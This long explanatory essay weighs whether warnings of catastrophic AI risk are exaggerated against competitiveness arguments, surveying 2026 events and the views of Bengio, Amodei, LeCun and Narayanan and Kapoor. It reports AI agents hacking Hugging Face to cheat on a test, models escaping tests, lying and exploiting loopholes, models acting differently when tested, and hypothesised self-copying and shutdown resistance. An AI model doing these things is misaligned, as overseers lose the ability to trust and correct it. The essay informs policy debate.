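# Are safety concerns about advanced AI exaggerated? Risk warnings weighed against competitiveness

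## What the dispute is about

Researchers, company leaders and politicians disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence is and what a country should give up to guard against the danger. The disagreement reached the general public in the second week of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Two days after the resignation, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings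 that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned instead about losing to China.

Trump's answer combined two claims that people often conflate: that the risk is small, and that it is worth taking because the alternative is worse. Expert estimates, laboratory tests and real incidents are evidence about how large the risk is. Whether it is worth taking depends on other factors, such as how burdensome safety rules are, how far ahead the United States is, and what a rival would do with the lead.

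The dispute goes back to May 2023 and was still unresolved in December 2026. It started when hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments met that November at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and again in Seoul in May 2024. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) noted that policymakers had moved away from discussing extinction by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Trump administration issued an AI Action Plan in July 2025 that cut rules on AI research, and an executive order that December that weakened state safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report was published, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. In September, Coxon resigned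 and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, according to Hagstrom's *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (2026). At the end of that month, Trump met AI executives and called for "tremendous self-regulation", according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026).

### The terms

Bengio and colleagues use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass deaths or the failure of systems a society depends on. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. The distinction matters because a good reason to doubt that AI could kill everyone may not be a reason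 to doubt that it could help kill a great many people.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that people also use "doom" for several different routes to disaster. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Another starts with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not want. This can happen without anyone intending harm. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit the training examples but was not the one its makers intended.

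Some misalignment is harmless, as when a system collects the wrong coin. The larger fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it access and opportunity. Sceptics can therefore dispute any of these conditions. Some experts deny that AI will ever have the ability, while others expect monitoring to catch the tendency before it does damage. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, since a person could instruct a system to escape oversight.

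A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualified in 2023 no longer come close, so a rule about "frontier models" applies to stronger systems every year. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Most warnings of extinction concern systems of that kind, which do not yet exist. The Nairobi Law Monthly reported that Hubinger described the risk from existing models as "low" but said he worried about what might follow if the technology began to improve itself.

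In the policy debate, pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces. Pre-emption, in American law, means that a federal rule displaces state laws on the same subject.

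Competitiveness is the ability of a country or its firms to keep pace with or lead rivals in building and using AI. The term covers very different contests. Firms compete for customers, staff and investment, and a safety rule that binds all rivals equally may cost a firm money without weakening its position against them. Economies compete by using AI as well as inventing it, so a country could build the best models and still gain less than a neighbour whose hospitals and factories adopt them sooner. Military powers compete for advantages in intelligence, cyberattack and weapons, where a lead of a few months might be decisive or might disappear before the armed forces had learned to use the new tools. The complaint that a rule "hurts competitiveness" is hard to assess until the speaker says which of these contests it would affect.

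### What "exaggerated" can mean

The most direct charge is that the estimated probability of harm is too high. Trump seemed to make this charge on 13 September, when he dismissed the concerns people were raising about AI as things that won't happen, according to CP24's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). A critic might instead accept that something will probably go badly wrong but argue that the warnings overstate how severe the harm would be, and that the realistic worst case is a wave of cyberattacks, far short of human extinction. Public figures blur the distinction between likelihood and severity. Axios set the 10% to 20% chance of extinction estimated by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, beside Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The two percentages aren't comparable because Amodei's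 estimate covers more outcomes than extinction.

The dispute is also about timing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Someone can think the predicted date was too early and still accept the rest of the warning: the probability over a longer period, the scale of the harm, the priority it deserves and the case for strict rules. The error is a reason to trust that engineer's dates less, but it is little evidence about whether runaway self-improvement can happen.

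A critic may also object to putting distant risks ahead of present harms. Regulators and researchers have limited time, and working on hypothetical superintelligence leaves them less of it for fraud or faulty medical advice. This objection is about priorities, so it can be fair even if every estimate of the distant risk is correct.

The last charge is that the policy demanded costs too much. Critics can make this charge, too, without disputing the risk estimates, because a policy's benefit depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people from 2% to 1%. It would save 100,000 lives in expectation, which can be weighed against its cost. A measure that leaves the chance at 2% saves nobody, while even a very small risk can justify a cheap precaution. So the size of the risk alone does not establish whether a particular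 ban, pause or testing requirement is wise.

A July 2025 Brookings commentary took the danger of advanced AI seriously but questioned how soon it would arrive and how much priority it deserved. It argued that AI firms were "not very close" to systems that could threaten humanity and that more urgent harms should come first. It also argued that building superintelligence before anyone had made progress on misalignment would be extremely risky, and that developers would eventually have to face the problem. The commentary relied partly on the claim that no evidence showed AI agents close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. By September 2026, Axios was reporting "breathtaking leaps" in areas including AI's ability to speed up AI research. This weakened the argument that the threat was distant, and therefore also the argument for giving it low priority.

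Critics also accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours large incumbents, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. This objection concerns the companies' motives, though it is easy to confuse with the others. If true, it would be a reason to discount the companies' testimony, but their warnings could still be correct, and the evidence would need checking either way.

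### Deciding before the evidence is in

An aviation regulator can estimate the risk of a type of aircraft by dividing crashes by flights. Nobody can do this for human extinction by AI, because it has never happened and the systems that might cause it are too new to have a record or do not exist yet. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a degree of belief. Axios observed that people inside a laboratory can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as it would hear the failure rate of an aeroplane.

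The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is weak evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose the chance of extinction were 10% over a decade, spread evenly, or about 1.05% a year. The chance of three safe years would then be about 97%, compared with 100% if there were no risk. Someone who began with even odds between these two hypotheses should still give the 10% hypothesis a probability of about 49% after three safe years. Even this small drop overstates the evidence against the warnings, because the people who issue them place most of the risk in later, more capable systems. The calculation shows only that the record so far barely helps to distinguish a 10% risk from none, not that the 10% figure is right.

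There are no past frequencies from which to estimate the risk of advanced AI, so people compare it to nuclear weapons, earlier panics about machines, or what happened to other species when humans arrived. Their answer depends largely on which comparison they choose, and there is no neutral rule for choosing one.

Governments have to decide what to do before the evidence is conclusive, a position Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Waiting is tolerable for most technologies because the first accidents are small and teach people how to prevent bigger ones. There are reasons to doubt that people will learn this way in time with AI. Conclusive proof that people can permanently lose control of an AI system would come only when they had already lost it. Testing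 before release might reveal the danger earlier, but Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. A developer that had published an open-weight model could not then recall it.

The speed of AI development makes this worse. The International AI Safety Report drew on evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Nine months later, Axios described a technology that had changed dramatically within a year. A careful international review is about the best evidence a government can hope for, but this one already described an earlier generation of models when the September argument began.

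Inconclusive evidence of serious danger does not by itself prove that governments should act early. If it did, any sufficiently terrible story would justify any precaution. Mistaken rules also do harm. Much of the practical disagreement is about whether AI will fail gradually. Those who expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour are in effect predicting that small, survivable failures will come before large ones. People who fear loss of control answer that a capable system may behave well when it detects that it is being tested, in which case the small failures might never appear.

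### Three positions

Most participants hold one or more of three positions. The first is that the warnings are justified because companies are building systems that could kill most people or escape human control, without knowing how to prevent it. The second is that the danger is much smaller, more distant or less urgent than the warnings suggest. The third is that, whatever the risk from AI, a country will end up in greater danger if it slows down while its rival presses on.

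People who believe the warnings are exaggerated often also believe that falling behind is worse, but neither belief implies the other. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, holds both. In an interview with Axios (2026), he called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and argued that overreaction could weaken America's competitive edge. The 2025 Brookings commentary described the alarm as premature without appealing to a race. Coxon rejects both beliefs. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports his account that many of his former colleagues see the hazards clearly and fear them, but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

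That last combination is why the two beliefs need to be kept separate. Proof that the risk was large would refute Huang's claim about "nonsense", but it would not change the mind of a researcher who already accepts the risk and fears the competitor more. That would require showing that the competitor would also slow down, or that its lead would be less dangerous than the race. Whether a lead protects a country also depends on the kind of harm. A leading country may be better placed to defend itself against a hostile power's misuse of AI, but being the first to build a superintelligence that nobody can control would not protect it.

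## The case that the warnings are justified

The argument that people could permanently lose control of AI has five premises:

1. AI systems are gaining abilities quickly and will come to outperform human experts.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the aims its developers intended.
3. Developers and users let systems do more and more without supervision.
4. Oversight improves more slowly than the systems do.
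5. Some of the failures that follow would be irreversible.

The premise about irreversible failures is a forecast. The other premises describe trends that people can already observe, but the conclusion also depends on a forecast that those trends will continue until systems are far more capable than they are now.

### How the argument works

The best-documented part of the case is the growth in AI's abilities. Bengio and colleagues reported that by the end of 2025, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help, could reliably complete some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress then sped up, with AI advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive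 self-improvement. People inside the companies can see that AI already speeds up their research, but whether this process will compound until it produces superintelligence is a forecast. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

The premise about training comes from the way developers build these systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can set its goals by editing those numbers by hand. Because this process selects only for good behaviour during training, a model with unintended aims can behave just like one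 with the intended aims until circumstances change, as the coin-collecting agent did until researchers moved the coin. Developers have also seen models lie to users and exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task, despite efforts to train this out.

A further claim is that a much more capable system would hold on to a wrong aim and pursue it against human wishes. The usual argument, which does not assume malice, is that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption. A system with the wrong aim would therefore be better able to achieve it if people could not switch it off. Scher and colleagues think such a system could then cause human extinction, either by killing people to stop them building a competitor or as a side effect of whatever it was doing.

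Developers and users are giving AI systems more autonomy because an agent that stops for approval at every step saves little work. Bengio and colleagues note that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage. No one yet knows how much authority people will hand over where a failure would be grave, such as in power grids or weapons.

Oversight has improved in absolute terms. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and it became harder to trick models into giving harmful answers. But Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release became more difficult over the same period, partly because models more often found loopholes in the tests. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger wrote of Anthropic's own position, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Ability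 and oversight can't be measured on a common scale, so the claim that ability is outrunning oversight is a judgement, though many of the people working on both share it.

Nobody has observed an irreversible loss of control. The fear is that a capable enough system could copy itself to computers its developers cannot reach, acquire money and other resources, and anticipate attempts to shut it down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns that self-improving models could put their own survival first and spread to networks around the world.

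All five premises have to be true, so doubt about any of them makes disaster less likely, but someone can doubt every premise and still end up near Hubinger's figure. If they give each premise a 63% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10%. If they regard the premises about abilities, training and autonomy as established, the remaining two need only a 32% chance each to give the same result. Being 95% sure of disaster would require about 99% confidence in every premise.

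### Misuse, which needs no misaligned system

Even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous if its user wants a weapon. Few people have the skill to cause mass death, which has long given society some protection, and AI may remove that protection. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen if able to. Among 30,000 specialists with the necessary skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.003. If AI extended that skill to 100 million people, the expected number would be ten.

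Those numbers are only illustrative, and the real evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and report that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI. They could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Amodei had predicted in June that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks, with serious risks from autonomous AI shortly after.

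Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though the tests did not show that they would. An attacker also needs materials, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to tell how much such obstacles still hold people back. Users can sometimes get around the safeguards by rephrasing a harmful request or splitting it into smaller steps.

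Even Scher and colleagues, who want a complete halt, think humanity could probably survive disasters of this kind. The misuse argument therefore supports warnings of catastrophe better than warnings of extinction. But it relies on fewer assumptions, and someone who finds an AI takeover far-fetched could still want strict testing because of misuse alone.

### What the people who accept the argument want

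The May 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", but it gave no probability, mechanism or policy proposal. This let people with very different views sign it, and they have since asked for very different things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want a halt to advanced AI development. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, have drafted a treaty to show what a halt, which might last decades, would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitors those above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model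 released in early 2025, took about four times the banned amount. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead. But their case for one does not depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction. They consider even a 10% chance unacceptable, because governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Whether a halt would work depends on whether governments could enforce it.

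Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited living scientists, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023. The International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, makes a more cautious case. It recommends no specific policy, and it distinguishes risks with robust evidence, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, from future risks for which the evidence consists of models, laboratory studies and theory. It favors layering several imperfect safeguards and preparing society to recover when some of them fail. This approach makes sense even if you don't know whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 20%, but preparing to recover won't help if a failure leaves people unable to do so.

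Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He only called the figure defensible, whereas Hubinger gave "more than 10%" as his own estimate, and neither derived the number from data.

### The warnings of 2026

The leaders of the AI companies are in the most awkward position, because they are building what they warn about. By July 2026, the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published detailed arguments for regulating frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies internet policy, counted 1,324 signatories. The signatories included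 Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Competitive pressure made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. This is a modest request, and people who doubt a slowdown will ever be necessary could agree to it as insurance.

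The Internet Governance Project called Anthropic's stance incoherent because an international effort would have to include China, and Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. The two policies are in tension, but they are not contradictory. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while guarding their technology from each other.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September reached a far larger audience. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon warned of superhuman systems that would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He thought many people at OpenAI, unlike his colleagues at Anthropic, did not understand what was at stake. He objected to private companies gambling on superintelligence at all, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on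 improving models' abilities.

Coxon presented no new technical evidence, so his posts are useful mainly as testimony about what people inside the companies believe. He wrote that executives and senior researchers often sound calmer in the press than in private, which, if true, is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch. A second former Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, who had worked on safety, wrote that week that humanity "may not survive this transition".

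Amodei's call for a slowdown followed on 12 September. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) had described the belief in inevitable doom as false and self-fulfilling, and had considered a substantial slowdown untenable. He changed his mind because AI research had accelerated and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Amodei argued that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could teach them more, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

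His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They may need government help to do this, because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but more slowly.

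The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit outside evaluators. Endorsing a slower pace is easy, though, and the evaluators Altman agreed to would only make it possible to verify a later agreement to slow down.

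On 30 November, Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for laws including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He explained that he builds AI because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build it, and a careful company at the front can push its rivals to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint has some merit, because the risk could depend on people's choices and still be large even if they choose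 well. Hubinger, who is responsible for much of the relevant work at Anthropic, does not think that work is clearly on track.

### Would people get a chance to correct the failure?

The argument is weakest where it moves from misbehaviour that people can correct to a permanent loss of control. No publicly known incident has come close to such a loss. The Hugging Face attack alarmed people in the industry, but by Amodei's account nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of tests, both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. This looks like how engineers have made other technologies safer. A sceptic can accept every documented case of misbehaviour and still expect developers to keep correcting problems this way.

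Amodei responds by imagining the same incident with stronger agents. He fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but the argument is about permanent loss, and people could survive this, disconnect machines and rebuild. For the loss to be permanent, the agents would also have to defeat every such attempt indefinitely.

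Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Correction works when a failed system is too weak to resist it, as every system so far has been. A long record of successful repairs would therefore be weak evidence that people could repair the first system able to resist. Test results may not help much either if models can recognise a test, and recursive self-improvement could leave only months between a system that people can correct and one that they cannot.

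This answer shows that past success does not guarantee future success, but it does not show that failure is likely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim that developers are off track. They point out that companies have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving harmful answers. That is some evidence of immaturity, but a sceptic could equally point out that work on the problem has made it less severe. The argument also risks becoming impossible to test. If bad behaviour shows that a model is misaligned and good behaviour shows that it is hiding something, nothing the model does could count against the warning. Proponents therefore need evidence that does not depend on behaviour alone, for example from methods that let researchers see what a model is computing.

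Supporters of a halt and supporters of a slowdown disagree mainly about how much studying current models will help make later ones safe. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and expects the lessons to carry over to their successors. Scher and colleagues expect the most important problems to be missing from current models. If Amodei is right, an extra year or two of study could remove much of the danger. If Scher and colleagues are right, it would mostly delay the disaster by that long.

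## The case that the warnings are exaggerated

Amodei and the supporters of a halt agree that AI is very dangerous but disagree about how to make it safe. Many critics doubt that it is so dangerous. Some expect engineers to correct AI's faults as they appear, and others expect society to adopt AI too slowly for a sudden catastrophe. Still others think the argument for catastrophe is badly made, or that it distracts from present harms and profits the companies that repeat it. These views are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others.

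### Gradual progress and countermeasures

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He has "zero concerns" about the rogue agents of 2026, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He explained his reasoning at length in a March 2024 interview, transcribed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

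LeCun first argues that superintelligence will develop gradually, not through a secret discovery that lets a machine take over once it is switched on. Researchers will first build systems about as intelligent as a cat and then improve them, which he expected to take at least a decade and probably much longer. He says engineers will add guardrails at each stage and fix the ones that fail. Many groups will be doing this at once, and none will stay far ahead because breakthroughs spread quickly. If one group's system goes rogue, he argues, the others can use theirs against it, which he describes as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI".

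He also rejects the comparison between AI and intelligent species that wiped out less intelligent ones. He argues that the desire to dominate has to be hardwired, as it is in social animals such as humans, baboons and wolves. Orangutans, which he considers almost as smart as people, lack it, and he argues that an AI system would too unless someone built it in. He compares making AI safe to developing the turbojet. Engineers never found a general principle that makes jet engines safe, but decades of refinement made them extremely reliable, and improving their performance also made them safer.

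The point about orangutans answers a weaker argument than the one Scher and colleagues make, which assumes only that a system would need to keep running to achieve its aim, not that it wants status or power for its own sake. LeCun's answer to their argument is a different design, "objective-driven" AI, which would choose its actions by optimising an explicit objective. Its designers could write rules into that objective, such as obeying humans. But in the same interview he agreed with critics who say that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, "are not controllable". His main reassurance therefore applies to a kind of system that companies have not yet adopted in place of LLMs.

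He accepts that some guardrails will be wrong and that engineers will have to correct them. The turbojet comparison is strained here, because an early engine that failed could kill the people on one aircraft but could not copy itself or interfere with the investigation. The comparison fits today's models better than the systems Scher and colleagues have in mind.

The "AI police" argument is better. Many warnings involve a single AI facing a helpless humanity, but a real one would face companies, banks and governments with comparable systems of their own. That makes total defeat less likely if the defenders' systems are trustworthy and ready in time, neither of which is certain. Companies that train their models in similar ways may give them similar faults, and defending may be harder than attacking because an attacker needs only one opening.

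LeCun's own comments on testing weaken his case. In June 2023 he called the idea of accidentally building an AI that escapes human control "preposterous", Fortune (2023) reported. He was confident that people would never give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer environments. In October 2026 he blamed the year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right that better engineering would have prevented them. But his 2023 argument relied on people testing AI safely, and some of the best-funded companies in the industry failed to do so.

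He also thinks that current AI is less capable than it looks. At Davos in January 2026, he said that LLMs succeed "because language is easy" but still can't handle the physical world, which is why nobody has a domestic robot (Fortune, 2026). In Seoul that October, he told reporters that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. That exception is large, because much of AI research is programming and mathematics, and programming is also the main skill a hacker needs.

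LeCun accepts that human-level AI is possible. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said it could arrive within five to ten years, through new designs with guardrails built in. He and the people he calls doomers disagree mostly about how fast it will come and whether people can recover from mistakes on the way. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports the same pattern across the wider debate on extinction.

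### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people are slow to put new technology to use. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing methods, developing products and adopting them. Methods can advance greatly in months, but organisations change slowly. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. Learning is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because it was unsafe to let them learn by trial and error on the road.

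Narayanan and Kapoor also think that organisations protect people from misaligned AI by giving a system more authority only after it has done well with less. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it takes the order literally and steals them. Its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world, and would control AI by limiting its power. Operators can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

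Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. The term does not imply that the risk is small. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it was not, and more measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it depends mostly on events that have not happened yet, so more observation will not settle it. On this view, a figure like Hubinger's has no sound basis, and governments should not use it in a cost-benefit calculation. They should instead pay for research and choose policies that help whichever side is right. That is sensible, but how much a government should spend on precautions in the meantime depends partly on how worried it is.

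This argument has an obvious weakness, which is that attackers do not have to wait for wider adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in a 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best example is software that automatically searches for security flaws, which has been "superhuman" for years and is available for anyone to download, yet became a standard defensive tool. They admit that earlier such transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able to take down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

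Resilience requires money and someone to organise it. In slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." In the reply to Thompson, he and Kapoor describe governments' efforts at resilience as underwhelming. So their reassurance about misuse depends on governments building resilience, which by their own account governments have mostly failed to do.

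They also hold that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against this, because it involved no customer. AI companies are also the fastest to adopt their own models. A hospital may take years to trust a new model, but an AI company can use one in its own research almost at once. So if AI starts to improve itself quickly, it will do so inside these companies, where slow adoption offers the least protection.

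Their position has since shifted. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani launched a research organisation and set out its worldview in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They still believe that human and organisational change will set the pace more than capability will, and they still want resilience at the centre of policy, with alignment as only one defence among many. They call AI transformative, but this was not new, since the 2025 essay had classed AI with electricity and the internet, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) had warned that "normal" does not mean mundane.

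Their view of what needs doing has changed. In 2025 they argued that people could stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions". In 2026 they wrote that adapting to advanced AI would require "dramatic institutional change". The first essay covered recursive self-improvement in a few sentences and judged a gradual increase in automation more likely. How to measure progress towards self-improvement is now the first question on their research agenda. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid improvement on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its progress on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. That is good evidence about the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the exercise as models improve. Citing "normal technology" as a reason to ignore self-improvement attributes to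 them a position they no longer hold, if they ever did.

### Weak arguments and missing evidence

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that the warnings are unscientific because the people who issue them offer no testable hypothesis and don't say what would prove them wrong. This is fair criticism of anyone who counts even good behaviour as evidence of misalignment. It weakens the overall case less, because researchers can test many steps in the argument, such as whether training produces unintended aims, whether models behave differently when they notice a test, and whether AI speeds up AI research. Nobody can test in advance whether humanity will lose control of a future system, but the same is true of Andreessen's own forecast that AI will save the world.

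In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume, without good evidence, that a self-improving system would keep improving at an accelerating rate. He notes that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures, and that a process can go no faster than its slowest part.

A hypothetical example shows why the growth assumption matters so much. Suppose AI does all AI research, its first doubling in ability takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third under seven. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. AI improves itself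 in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion. Thorstad complains that nobody has shown which case is closer to the truth.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, analysed the slowest step, which is often an experiment. In the model, an agent picks ideas to test. With probability *b*, its intelligence, it picks the best productive idea available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*, the share of ideas that are productive. Its chance of success on each try is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. An agent with *b* = 0.9 succeeds nearly nine times as often per try as one with *b* = 0.1 when good ideas are very rare, and about five times as often when one idea in ten is good. Greater intelligence reduces the number of wasted tests but does not make each test faster. In the simulations, even an agent that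 always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in the physical world, and 9.4 when they were as fast as computer code.

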